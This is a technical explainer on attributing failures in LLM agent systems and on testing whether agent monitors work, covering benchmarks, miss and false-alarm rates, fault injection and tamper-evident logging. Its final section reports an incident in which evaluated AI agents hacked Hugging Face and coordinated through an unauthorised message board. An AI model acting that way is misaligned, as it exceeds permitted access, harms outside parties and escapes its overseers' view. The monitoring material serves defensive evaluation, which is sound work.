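Live rules stop only the failures that someone anticipated. People notice other failures by their effects, sometimes days later, and then have to find the model output, tool result or handoff between agents that went wrong. Researchers call this failure attribution. *Beyond Black-Box Benchmarking* (Moshkovich, Eder and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 38 practitioners, 77% of whom struggled to diagnose root causes.

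### The first error and the decisive error

In this variant of the example run, email A's invoice arrives as a scanned page, and a tool converts it to text.

1. The sorting call wrongly returns "urgent" for the newsletter.
2. The scan reader returns €9,200 for an invoice that says €4,200.
3. The action call requests `schedule_payment` for €9,200.
4. The payment server sends the money.
5. A final model call tells the user that the invoice is settled.
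6. On Thursday, the bank refuses a payment to another supplier because the account is short.

The first wrong step, the sorting call, did no harm because the word "urgent" for email C would have led the program down the same branch. The decisive step is the one whose correction would have prevented the failure, which here is the scan reader's result. The responsible component is the one that acted at the decisive step, so it is the scan reader, not the model that requested the payment.

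*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) defines the decisive step of a failed run as the earliest step where replacing the action with a correct one would make the run succeed.

In their definition, the actions after *t* change "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this would make the newsletter error decisive, because the scan reader's later mistake would disappear too. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a clearer version in which the run continues from the corrected state, so later components can still make mistakes.

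The best place for a repair is sometimes later than the earliest decisive step. If the text of email A had also stated €4,200, the action call could have detected the conflict, and correcting either the scan reading or the action call would have prevented the failure. The scan reader would still be the responsible component, but comparing the two amounts before every payment would also catch errors from other tools.

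### Working backwards from the effect

1. Describe the failure in a way that a program can check, such as "the amount paid differs from the amount on the invoice".
2. Start at the payment and follow its links back. The data links lead from the amount to the action call, the scan reader and the scan. A control link leads to the sorting call, whose answer let the action call run.
3. At each step, compare what went in with what came out. The action call received €9,200 and passed on €9,200, so the error came from further back. The scan reader received €4,200 and returned €9,200, so it is a candidate. The sorting call is another, because it mislabelled the newsletter.
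4. Correct the earliest candidate and replay the run from there several times, with the tools disconnected. Replay the uncorrected run as well for comparison.
5. If the failure remains, undo that correction and try the next candidate. If no single correction works, try two together.

Correcting the sorting call changes nothing, while correcting the scan reader's result leads to a payment of €4,200.

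The search depends on its links, but those that pass through a model call are estimates, and a missing link can hide the real cause. An omitted step leaves no link to follow, so if the assistant should have compared the invoice with a purchase order and didn't, the analyst can discover this only by checking the trace against what the task required.

Looking for the step that caused a failure by comparing the failed run with a successful one can mislead, because the first difference between them may have nothing to do with the failure. Moshkovich and colleagues gave a calculator agent each of its problems five times. On purely mathematical problems, its accuracy didn't vary between repeats, but its execution paths varied widely.

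### Asking a model to read the trace

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a language model could find the decisive step from the log alone. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of these systems, and their logs have at most ten steps. The other system, Magentic-One, was built by hand and has logs of up to 130 steps.

The study tested three ways to find the decisive error in a log. In the first, the model read the whole log and named the agent and the step responsible. In the second, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it noticed. In the third, it chose the half of the log it thought contained the error, then repeated this on the chosen half until one step remained. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy in percent when it was also given the correct answer to the original task.

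| Method | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| Whole log | 54.3 | 12.5 | 55.2 | 5.3 |
| Step by step | 35.2 | 25.5 | 34.5 | 7.0 |
| Halving | 44.1 | 24.0 | 51.7 | 6.9 |

Naming the agent that caused a failure is easier than naming the step, because one agent may act many times in a run. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a prediction can identify the wrong step and still name the right agent. A developer who learns only that "the action call" failed still has to find which of its 20 calls was at fault.

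Step-by-step reading looks for the first wrong step, so in the invoice variant it would stop at the newsletter. Halving can't recover from choosing the wrong half. A log of 64 steps needs six choices, and if each is right 90% of the time, all six are right only 53% of the time. Halving works well in ordinary debugging because a test shows which half contains the fault, but here each choice relies on the model's judgment.

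Zhang and colleagues also combined two of the methods. The model read the whole log to choose an agent, then went through that agent's steps one by one. This raised step accuracy on Magentic-One from 7.9% to 12.3%, averaged over tests with and without the correct answer. But it used about 149,000 tokens, compared with 17,000 for reading the whole log once.

### Results from 2026

Those scores are now out of date. Deng and colleagues reran the three methods on Who&When with GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, and compared them with their own method, DeFA. The ranges are percentages and span the three models.

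| Method | Agent | Exact step | Within one step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole log | 62.0–62.5 | 14.7–17.9 | 46.2–46.7 |
| Step by step | 41.3–46.7 | 22.3–27.2 | 41.3–41.8 |
| Halving | 54.9–64.1 | 31.5–37.5 | 44.6–49.5 |
| DeFA | 68.5–72.3 | 48.9–52.7 | 55.4–57.1 |

DeFA resembles the backward search, but a model infers many of the links. DeFA connects tool requests to their results and finds places where a later step uses earlier content. It then lists suspicious steps and traces where their information came from and what later steps did with it. Without replaying the run, a model then judges which correction would have prevented the failure.

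In one example, a browsing agent retrieves a table of films at step 12. At step 16, another agent compares two rankings and leaves out a film that is in the table, and step 19 reports five shared films instead of six. DeFA correctly identifies step 16 as the failure, where the agent had the information but used it wrongly.

DeFA beats a single prompt containing the whole log by about 34 points at identifying the exact step, but by only about 10 when predictions one step away also count. The lead shrinks because nearly 30% of the whole-log predictions were off by exactly one step. The model may have miscounted, or it may have picked the reply to the faulty message instead of the message itself. For someone who will read the neighbouring steps anyway, the single prompt provides much of the benefit.

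Scores are much higher on Who&When Pro, a set of about 12,000 failed runs created by injecting errors. On 300 of its text runs, reading the whole log found the exact step in 68–72% of cases, and DeFA found it in 76–80%. DeFA identified the right agent in 75–85% of the 89 runs used for that measure. The location of an injected error is known, and the error may stand out in an otherwise sound run. *BLADE* (2026) also had to remove metadata that revealed the injected positions. Results on a company's own failures will probably be closer to those on the original Who&When.

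Imperfect diagnoses can still improve accuracy on later tasks. When Deng and colleagues gave DeFA's diagnoses to Trace2Skill, a system that turns lessons from past runs into reusable instructions, accuracy rose by 6 to 15 points compared with Trace2Skill's usual process.

Another approach is to train a model specifically for attribution. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes AgenTracer as a version of Qwen3-8B trained by reinforcement learning on about 2,500 failed runs with labelled steps. Its developers created the labels by replaying runs with corrections and by injecting faults. A model of this size should take little compute to run, but *ReCast* (2026) reports that AgenTracer's 8B model isn't publicly available.

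The Aegis dataset is larger, with 9,500 runs, but it labels only the responsible agent, not the step. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) doubt the reliability of both datasets' labels because automated pipelines produced them. The method in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) avoids this problem by learning from failed runs without step labels.

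### Benchmarks that classify errors

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) sets a different task, finding every error in a trace and naming its type. Its 148 traces, in an OpenTelemetry-based format, come from agents that answer research questions or fix software. Annotators found 841 errors, an average of 5.7 per trace, so a model that finds an error hasn't necessarily found the cause of the failure. About 42% of the errors were badly formatted output or ignored instructions, and many of these had little impact.

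The best model in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both the location and the type right for 18.3% of errors in the research traces and 5.0% in the software traces. Its accuracy for location alone was 54.6% on the research traces.

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues present MAST, a taxonomy of failures that classifies whole runs. They developed it from 150 traces and released a dataset of more than 1,600 annotated traces from seven frameworks. A MAST label such as "incorrect verification" suggests what kind of repair to look for but not which step to change. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the taxonomy to its own agents and reported a prevalence of 9.1% for incorrect verification and 15.7% for repeated steps.

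MAST's categories come from agents that share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds failures between agents that serve different parties, such as one agent never discovering what the other can do.

### How far experts agree

Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the Who&When dataset. They were uncertain about 15–30% of their own labels and discussed those cases until everyone agreed. The single final label doesn't record that uncertainty. The experts chose the "decisive" step by reading logs and checking websites. They didn't correct the step and rerun the system, so the label reflects their judgement of what a correction would have done.

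Four annotators labelled TRAIL. When reviewers checked 63 of its traces, they changed 5–6% of the spans, which Deshpande and colleagues interpret as high agreement. But agreement is easier to reach when reviewing existing labels than when labelling traces independently. Only 29% of spans contained an error, so the changes may also have affected more than 5–6% of the errors.

Three experts independently labeled every step of 289 failed runs for a study by In and colleagues. In up to about 60% of cases, the experts disagreed about which steps caused the failure. In one example, one analyst expected the agents to search the web first, while another accepted starting with code, so the two would identify different steps as the first mistake.

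In and colleagues conclude that models performed badly on earlier benchmarks because those benchmarks accepted only one answer. When they sampled a model several times, its answers covered many of the experts' different views. Several guesses are more likely to include an acceptable answer than one, so their result doesn't show that a single diagnosis is reliable. But even a perfect analyst would lose marks on a benchmark that accepts only one label when that label is debatable. A company can also ask a model for five diagnoses, rank the steps by votes and test the top few by replay.

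### Why localisation still fails

Much of the difficulty comes from long traces. On Magentic-One logs of 93 to 130 steps, all three 2025 methods had step accuracy near zero. TRAIL's research traces averaged 287,000 tokens, and the longest had 7.5 million, more than seven times GPT-4.1's input limit. DeFA splits long traces into parts and gives the model one part in full with summaries of the rest. This makes the task manageable, but a summary could leave out the €4,200 that reveals the error.

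Sometimes the trace lacks the evidence needed to identify the step that caused the failure. Zhang and colleagues' annotators had to revisit websites to learn whether an agent had overlooked information or the information wasn't there. If the invoice assistant's trace keeps the scan reader's text but not the scan, an analyst can't tell whether the scan reader misread the invoice or the supplier made a mistake.

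The correct outcome may be unknown, so *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) runs most of its tests without a reference answer. GPT-4o's step-by-step accuracy on the short Who&When logs fell from 25.5% to 15.3% when the reference answer was removed. *MAESTRO* (2026) adds that failed runs often finish without any error signal, and that model judges may disagree about the cause even when given identical inputs.

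A failure can also have several sufficient causes. Suppose the scan reader returns the wrong amount and the action call independently selects the wrong supplier. Correcting only one error still leaves a wrong payment, so neither step is decisive under the definition, even though correcting both would make the run succeed.

In other cases, the agents had several chances to correct an early error. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examines 3,211 failed runs and attributes them less to isolated first errors than to failures of repair, verification and agreement. A benchmark that always labels the earliest decisive error as the cause would direct attention away from those later failures.

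A judge may also favour the step where the symptom appears, such as the false message that the invoice is settled, because the contradiction is easiest to notice there. Accuracy scores don't show this bias because they count early and late misses the same way. To measure it, a team can take failures it has already explained and record how many steps before or after the decisive step each prediction falls. If most predictions are late, giving the judge the links that lead back from the symptom may help.

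A judge that is often wrong about single runs can still reveal a pattern across many runs. On the Magentic-One logs, all three 2025 methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as responsible for the most failures. The company could use a model's verdicts to decide which component to improve first, and reserve replay for failures that need an individual explanation, such as the €9,200 payment.

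## Testing whether the monitoring works

When a monitor raises no alarm, either nothing went wrong or the monitor missed a problem. To find out which, the company has to create events whose correct record it already knows and compare that record with the monitor's report. It can do this on a copy of the assistant with a test inbox and a payment server that moves no money.

| Test | The monitoring passes if |
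| --- | --- |
| Perform one known action on each action path | Each action appears exactly once, in the right trace, with the right arguments |
| Plant unique values at sources | The monitor reports every planted value that reaches a sink, in at least 100 varied trials for each kind of flow |
| Break model calls, tools and messages between agents | The ordinary fields of the trace show each fault and where it happened |
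| Run harmless cases that resemble harmful ones | Staff can review the number of false alarms expected per day |
| Change the model, framework or prompt | The affected tests pass again |

Published benchmarks can't replace these tests. In their survey, Wang and colleagues listed 25 benchmark entries and found none that covers the whole chain from evidence and tool results, through memory and the final answer, to changes in outside systems and their repair. None labels more than one of the survey's nine types of relation between steps, and none scores whether a record helps anyone repair damage.

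The survey began with 15 well-known works and followed citations in both directions until nothing new met its criteria. It gave a benchmark full credit for a capability only if it released labels for each case and a score computed from them. The coding was done jointly, without an independent second coder, and different starting works might have led to other benchmarks. The finding therefore applies to the survey's catalogue and not to everything published.

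The invoice assistant's chain is short enough to test end to end. The company can put email C in the test inbox, restart the assistant, send Wednesday's invoice, and then search the record for everything C influenced. The search should return the saved note and both payments. If the company then deletes the note and reruns Wednesday, the assistant should produce a payment without C's label.

### One known action per path

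An action path, such as a tool call, a subprocess or a direct network connection, is a route from the model's output to an effect. The test should feed prepared model outputs to the harness instead of calling a model, so that every run takes the same actions. It also needs a record made outside the monitoring, because missing actions can't be found from the trace alone. For payments, this can be the payment server's ledger. If each test payment has a different amount, such as €1.01 and €1.02, every ledger entry should match exactly one span.

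*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) tests security controls this way, using operating system kernel events as the second record. Before each measurement, it sends an action that the control must refuse, and it continues only after the control has refused the action and the refusal appears in the log. Without this step, a control that is still starting up would look like one that can't observe the path. In one setup, the harness and a gateway (a server that relays calls) checked every tool call, yet eight of the 15 test actions, including file writes and network connections, took effect without any check.

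Some faults can be detected without a second record. Wang and colleagues suggest checking the recorded order of events for contradictions, such as a run using an item after someone had invalidated it. The company can count these in live traffic every day.

### Planted values

To test content flow, the tester puts a unique value, such as the invoice reference QX-7F3A, into an email. If that reference appears in the payment call's arguments, it came from the email, and the monitor should report the email as its source.

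A run tests the monitoring only if the model copies the value, so the prompt should give it a reason to do so. The model may ignore a random marker at the end of an email. In the test by Xu and colleagues, models repeated the value word for word in 476 of 600 prompts, and Gemma did so in only 100 of its 150. A team that wants 100 usable trials should therefore plan for more than 100 runs.

Even exact copies like these can reveal that a monitor is weak. In the same test, AttnTrace reported only 34–76% of them, depending on the model, and RTBAS reported 42–77%.

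In harder tests, the value changes form between the input and the action. For example, an email gives the amount as "four thousand two hundred and seventeen euros", and the payment contains 4217. Searching the email for "4217" won't find a match, but the amount's origin is still certain if no other input contains it.

Control influence leaves no planted value at the sink, so the tester needs a request that almost always changes the action. Suppose an email requests early payment, and counterfactual tests show that the assistant pays early in 95% of runs with the request and 5% without it. At least 90 of every 95 early payments in runs with the request then depend on it, so if the monitor doesn't link an early payment in these runs to the email, it has almost certainly missed the influence.

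Memory needs separate tests, with a restart between writing and reading. On Cai and colleagues' TaintBench benchmark, NeuroTaint had its lowest recall on the memory framework Mem0, finding seven of ten flows.

### What a clean result proves

If the monitor misses a share *p* of flows and the trials are independent, the chance of no misses in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

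```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n
```

A hundred trials without a miss support only the claim that the miss rate is below 3%. Showing that it is below 1% takes 300 such trials. The ten flows that TaintBench has for each framework are too few to support a strong claim, since even a perfect score is compatible with a miss rate of up to 26%.

Xu and colleagues had between 100 and 137 proven flows per model, so they claim a miss rate below 3% for each. Pooling all 476 flows would lower that bound to about 0.6%, but it would then describe an average over four models, and an application may use only one.

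The formula fails if the trials aren't independent. If the tester writes one email and changes only the reference number 100 times, the monitor may pass or fail every trial for the same reason, so the 100 trials may provide little more evidence than one. The emails should differ in wording, length, supplier and position in the prompt. Even then, the limit applies only to flows like the ones tested, so planted references provide no limit for control influence.

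Repeating a failed test can also make a weak monitor look good. A monitor with a 3% miss rate has about a 5% chance of passing a batch of 100 trials with no misses. If a team runs ten batches without fixing anything, the chance that at least one passes is 39%. A team that wants to allow one miss should decide this beforehand and run about 160 trials to support the same 3% limit.

### Injected faults

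Fault injection tests whether a failure is visible in the trace. Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, present llmmas-otel, a tool that adds both OpenTelemetry spans and faults to an existing application. The developer marks where agents exchange messages, call tools and call models. A configuration rule then chooses one of these places and a fault:

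- It can delay, drop or shorten a message between agents.
- It can make a tool slow, unavailable or unresponsive, or return a malformed result.
- It can delay a model call, make it fail with a timeout, rate limit or network error, or return malformed output.

The affected span stays in its usual place in the tree and gains attributes that name the fault and the rule behind it. A developer can then compare the faulty run with a normal one, although llmmas-otel doesn't yet automate the comparison.

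These extra attributes can make a test too easy. The injector writes `llmmas.fault.injected=true` itself, so the trace would contain that mark even if the instrumentation recorded nothing about a real timeout. The tester should hide the injector's attributes and check whether the remaining fields identify the fault. For the invoice assistant, the results should look like this:

| Injected fault | What the record should contain |
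| --- | --- |
| The action call times out | A `chat` span with an error, and another span if the harness tries again |
| The action call returns invalid JSON | The raw output, the parsing error and no payment |
| The payment server schedules the payment, but its reply gets lost | Numbered attempts under `call_1`, and one payment in the server's ledger |
| A message to an outside agent disappears | A span for sending the message and none for receiving it |
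| The rule monitor crashes | A refused payment and the reason for the refusal |
| The wrapper around the model client stops working | An alarm from the daily comparison with the provider's usage count |

Seyedghorban and colleagues tested only one kind of fault, delays. They ran 30 programming tasks five times each under three conditions: with no fault, with a one-second delay in the planning phase's first model call, and with a one-second delay in a message from the planning agent to the coding agent. In a small demonstration with two agents, the delayed message lengthened runs by an average of 1.3 seconds. In ChatDev, a larger system of software agents, the delayed message lengthened runs by 59 seconds and the delayed model call by 48 seconds.

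The researchers attribute the ChatDev figures to a small delay cascading through later steps. Ordinary variation between runs could also explain them, because a delay doesn't change the text that any agent receives, and ChatDev's runs can take different paths even without a fault. The median increases were much smaller, 7 seconds for the message and 14 for the model call, so a few long runs account for much of the average increases. The paper doesn't compare one set of fault-free runs with another, which would show how large a difference chance alone can produce. A team should make that comparison before attributing a slowdown to an injected fault.

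### Harmless lookalikes and base rates

Harmless lookalikes, in which an action resembles content that did not influence it, test whether the monitor detects actual flows or only resemblances. In the invoice assistant, two suppliers might ask for the same amount, or the user might type payment details that also appear in an email. A newsletter advertisement might contain "pay today" when the user has already asked for immediate payment. The tester should confirm each case by replacing the suspected source and checking that the action stays the same.

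Even a low rate of false alarms can overwhelm reviewers when harmful flows are rare. Suppose a company has 10,000 runs a day, 10 of which contain a harmful flow, and its monitor performs as well as NeuroTaint did on TaintBench. NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the flows and raised false alarms in 16 of 200 clean scenarios (8%).

```
Correct alarms:  10 × 0.935    ≈ 9
False alarms:    9,990 × 0.08  ≈ 799
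Precision:       9.35 / (9.35 + 799.2) ≈ 1.2%
```

NeuroTaint's precision on TaintBench was 92.1% because half of its scenarios contained a flow. Even if the monitor found all ten harmful flows, the company's precision would still be about 1.2%. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. Confirming a rate that low would take about 3,200 clean runs with no false alarms.

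Ordinary traffic may produce fewer false alarms, because 15 of NeuroTaint's 16 came from the 20 clean scenarios that Cai and colleagues deliberately made hard. At the rate for the other 180 clean scenarios, the company would get about 56 false alarms a day, and 14% of its alarms would be correct. The company should therefore measure the daily false-alarm rate on a random sample of its own runs and use the lookalikes to find out what causes the false alarms.

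A second check can remove many false alarms. Cai and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 review the flows that NeuroTaint reported. It rejected all 16 false alarms, and the two steps together still caught 89.5% of the harmful scenarios. But the test had only 200 clean scenarios, so the true false alarm rate could be as high as 1.5%. At 10,000 runs a day, that could mean 150 false alarms a day, with fewer than 6% of all alarms being real.

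### Misses and false alarms of model-based monitors

Many monitors are language models that read a response and judge whether something is wrong. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models in this role on 3,010 samples. Each example of misbehaviour has a benign counterpart for the same task, so a monitor can't score well by recognising the topic. The misbehaviour includes writing insecure code, giving in to a user's wrong suggestion, and exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored.

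Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%. Models with lower miss rates tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54. Changing only the monitor's prompt had a similar effect. The table compares a prompt that asks only for a verdict with one that also asks the monitor to quote its evidence. All values are percentages.

| Monitor | Misses, verdict only | Misses, with evidence | False alarms, verdict only | False alarms, with evidence |
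| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 | 25 | 32 | 50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17 | 13 | 41 | 53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15 | 7 | 36 | 58 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30 | 20 | 39 | 36 |

Asking for evidence reduced misses in all four models but increased false alarms in three. Yang and colleagues suggest that a monitor told to find evidence may read too much into harmless text.

Training a monitor on known cases helped mainly with similar cases. A version of Qwen3-4B missed 59% of the insecure code in the test before it was trained on examples of insecure code, and none afterward. But after that training it still missed 86% of the cases where code exploited a loophole in the task. A team that trains its own monitor should therefore keep some kinds of failure out of the training data and test on those.

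These rates may not carry over to the invoice assistant. The benchmark contains answers, code and reasoning, not traces of tool calls, and the researchers provoked much of the misbehaviour with misleading cues. They also tested mainly cheaper models, and newer ones may do better. The trade-off between misses and false alarms is more likely to persist, so a report on any monitor should state both rates and the exact prompt that produced them.

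### After a change

Tests of known actions and most tests with injected faults can use prepared model outputs, so the team can run them automatically on every new version of the software. The team should also rerun them after operating system updates, because Toyoda and colleagues found that one kernel-level control loaded on only one of the three kernel versions they tried.

Tests with planted values and lookalikes need the real model. The team should repeat them whenever the assistant's model or prompts change, or the monitor's model, prompt or threshold changes. When the assistant's model is new, the tester must first check that the planted text still influences what the assistant does, because if the assistant ignores the text, the monitor is right not to raise an alarm.

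A provider can also update a hosted model without notice, so a small daily test is worthwhile. Suppose the company runs 20 varied planted-value trials a day and an update raises the miss rate to 3%. The chance of seeing at least one miss is 46% on the first day and 95% within five days. If the update raises the miss rate to 20%, the chance on the first day is 99%.

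## Cost, privacy and integrity of the record

The invoice assistant makes so few model calls that its company could analyse all of them with almost any method, but a company running a larger application has to be more selective. Suppose an application makes 100,000 model calls a day with four placeholders each, which gives a tracker 400,000 placeholders to process daily. The table applies the unit costs that Xu and colleagues measured for Sightline and its alternatives to this workload.

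| Method | Unit cost | Cost per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One outside model labels every placeholder | $0.041 per placeholder | $16,400 |
| Three outside models vote on every placeholder | $0.123 per placeholder | $49,200 |
| An outside model writes a replacement for every placeholder | $0.015 per placeholder | $6,000, plus GPU time |
| Sightline reads every call | 0.12–0.20 s per call | 3.3–5.6 GPU-hours |
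| GIF scores every call | 7–14 times as long as Sightline | About 23–78 GPU-hours |

A single outside labeller takes about 13 seconds per placeholder, so it would have to run 60 requests in parallel day and night. Sightline's reading pass would occupy one GPU for less than a quarter of the day, which would cost $7 to $11 a day at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

The reading pass may take longer in practice, because Xu and colleagues timed only 50 calls per model on small models, and prompts late in an agent's run can be very long. If all 100,000 calls came within eight working hours, the GPU would receive an average of about 3.5 calls a second and could process five a second at 0.20 seconds each. Calls arrive unevenly, so a queue would form in a busy minute. This would delay any payment that has to wait for the labels, but it does no harm if the labels are for later investigation.

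Fixed rules take almost no time. At the 0.3 milliseconds per tool call that Ferrando measured, checking 100,000 tool calls a day would add 30 seconds. Counterfactual tests take far more computation. Repeating each of those calls 34 times would require 3.4 million model calls a day, but testing 50 selected actions would require only 1,700. The company can therefore apply rules to every tool call and a reading pass to every model call, and reserve the repeats for actions that someone has to explain. Sending a random 1% of placeholders to an outside labeller to check the reading pass would add $164 a day.

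### Storing each message once

Each prompt repeats the conversation so far, so storing every prompt in full saves the same text again and again. For a run of 50 turns that adds 2,000 tokens per turn, the totals are:

```
Full prompts:    2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2,550,000 tokens
Additions only:  2,000 × 50               =   100,000 tokens
```

Doubling the length of the run roughly quadruples the total for full prompts but only doubles the total for additions. If the 100,000 daily calls came from 2,000 such runs, full prompts would take about 20 GB a day at four bytes per token, and additions 0.8 GB. Storing 20 GB on disk is cheap, but monitoring services often charge much more, and OpenTelemetry warns that recorded messages may exceed the services' size limits. Storing full prompts also makes deletion harder, because a password in the first message ends up in 50 stored prompts.

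To avoid storing the same message with every call, the harness can save each message once and give it an identifier. The record of each call then needs only the ordered list of identifiers, the placeholder positions and a hash of the finished prompt (a short fingerprint computed from its text). To repeat a call, an analyst rebuilds the prompt from the list and checks it against the hash. Each call needs its own list because the harness may shorten or summarise old messages during a run. If it does, adding each new message to the previous prompt would produce a prompt that the model never received.

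### Which runs to keep

A company may still not want to keep every run. With head sampling, it decides whether to keep a run when the run starts. For example, the harness selects 1% of runs at random and passes the decision to other services in the last part of `traceparent`. This takes little work, but the decision can't depend on how the run ends. If 10 of a day's 10,000 runs are harmful, there is a 90% chance that the sample contains none of them. Head sampling also loses connections between runs. If the harness sampled Tuesday's and Wednesday's runs independently, the chance of keeping both would be one in 10,000.

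With tail sampling, a collector holds a run's spans until the run ends, then keeps the run if it contains an error, an alarm or a payment. This preserves failures that are visible by then. But a run that only saved a harmful note to memory would look ordinary, and the collector would discard it before the note affected a payment in a later run. The collector should also keep every run that writes to memory. Tail sampling requires enough space to hold the spans of all unfinished runs, and those spans can be lost if the collector crashes.

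The third option is to record only the sinks, storing every payment, email and memory write with its arguments and run identifier, but no prompts. The company would have a complete list of effects and could find the saved note and both early payments. But it could not repeat the action call or learn that email C had asked for early payment.

These options work better together. The company can record all sinks, keep the text of all runs for a short period such as 30 days, and keep it longer for any run connected to an alarm, a complaint or a stored note.

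Sampling may not reduce the amount of stored text. OpenTelemetry lets applications add a hook that uploads prompts and outputs to a separate store, and it recommends calling this hook whether or not the sampler keeps the span. A company that reduces sampling from 100% to 1% could therefore still store every prompt.

### Exact text and personal data

Tuesday's prompts contain names, bank details and anything else suppliers put in their emails. If the trace includes the prompts, everyone with access to the monitoring dashboard can read them. But the counterfactual test for email C needs the exact prompt, since the model might choose a different action if the prompt were redacted.

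OpenTelemetry's April 2026 guidance describes two ways to store prompts and outputs when an application opts in to recording them. Storing them directly on the spans suits pre-production systems and storage that complies with privacy rules. For production systems with large volumes or sensitive data, the guidance recommends keeping the text in external storage and putting only a reference on the span. A company can then let developers read the timings without letting them read the text. The guidance does not yet define a common format for these references, so each company has to choose its own.

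Redaction is the right choice for passwords and access keys. A test with disconnected tools doesn't need a working key, so the stored copy can contain a fake one of the same length. Names and account numbers are harder to remove because an analyst may need to follow them from an email to a payment. Replacing a supplier's name with the same stand-in everywhere lets the analyst trace it, although the replacement still changes the prompt. Automatic redaction also misses some data, such as an account number spelled out in words when the filter looks for digits.

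A hash can confirm that a copy matches the original, but it can't restore deleted text. It also protects short values poorly. There are only 10 million possible amounts from €0.01 to €100,000.00, and a laptop can hash all of them in seconds to find the one that matches. A keyed hash prevents this, provided the company stores the secret key separately.

The protected store can encrypt the text of each run with a separate key, admit only people who are investigating a specific incident, and log each time someone reads a prompt. Deleting a run's key makes every copy of its text unreadable, including those in backups. An outside labeller also counts as a reader, because sending it 400,000 placeholders a day would give its provider much of the personal data in the company's prompts. A local reading pass keeps that data on the company's machines.

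The company should account for the application's memory when it sets the retention period. If it deletes Tuesday's prompts after 30 days but keeps the note, a payment in December could result from an instruction whose origin nobody can check. The company should keep email C for as long as the note exists, or delete both together.

Companies in the European Union (EU) have legal duties both to keep logs and to limit them. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Once these duties apply, Articles 19 and 26(6) require the providers of high-risk systems and the organisations using them to keep the logs for at least six months. An invoice assistant is probably not a high-risk system, and a log of events doesn't have to contain every prompt in full. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data no longer than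 is necessary for its purpose. Wang and colleagues list auditing that protects privacy among the field's open challenges.

### Making changes detectable

An investigator also has to know whether someone has altered the record. Wang and colleagues use the term "trace assurance" for protection against such tampering. In the 71 works they surveyed, they found little reporting of traces that reveal tampering or come with proof of which software produced them. Some systems may have protections that their papers don't mention, but a buyer shouldn't assume so.

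The first protection is to run the program that stores the record under its own account, outside the agent's environment, so that the agent can send it events but can't edit old ones. The second is append-only storage, which accepts new entries but blocks changes and deletions until the retention period ends.

A hash chain makes changes visible if these protections fail. Each record's hash also covers the hash before it:

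```
h₁ = H(r₁)
h₂ = H(h₁, r₂)
h₃ = H(h₂, r₃)
```

If someone changes record r₂, h₂ and every later hash stop matching. But someone who controls the writer can recalculate those hashes, and deleting the last ten records leaves a shorter chain that is still valid. To limit both problems, the company can send the latest hash and the number of records to an outside party every hour. If the chain covers the encrypted text, the company can later delete the encryption key without breaking the chain.

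*Traccia* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026) is a vendor's paper about its own commercial product, which adds SHA-256 hashes to OpenTelemetry traces and packages them as evidence for the AI Act, including the three articles on logs. Hashes can support a claim that a log is unchanged, but whether the log satisfies an article also depends on what the company chose to record.

Attestation is a signed statement from a computer's hardware about the software it is running. It can show that the computer was running the approved version of the software that writes the record.

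Inaccurate clocks can also put events in the wrong order. If the payment server's clock is three seconds slow, the record may show the payment before the model requested it. Synchronising the clocks reduces this error, and sequence numbers and parent-child links preserve the order even when the clocks differ.

These measures mainly protect information that has already reached the writer. If a tool's result is false when it arrives, a hash chain preserves the false result.

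### The records of the Hugging Face attack

An incident in July 2026 tested several of these protections. Agents that OpenAI was evaluating on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), an outside investigation appeared the same day. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research carried it out.

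The outside report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), relies mainly on a copy of an unauthorised message board that the agents had created, with more than 70,000 messages and files. It also relies on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions, many of them millions of tokens long. By matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them, METR established that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. It could also trace how one agent's discovery led others to change their plans.

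The agents chose their own names on the board, so METR had to find each message's writer by searching the transcripts. These searches also tested whether the transcripts were complete, which the investigators might otherwise have wrongly assumed. METR's early set of about 285 transcripts contained the writers of only three of 15 sampled messages about Hugging Face. OpenAI ran a larger check and estimated the set's coverage at roughly 30%. It then supplied a broader set, and METR estimates that the final collection covers just over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

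The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR reconstructed the action times and checked its method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls. An ordinary span for each tool call would have recorded its exact time. Most transcripts were also missing a little activity, partly because it was lost when the agents' containers were reset.

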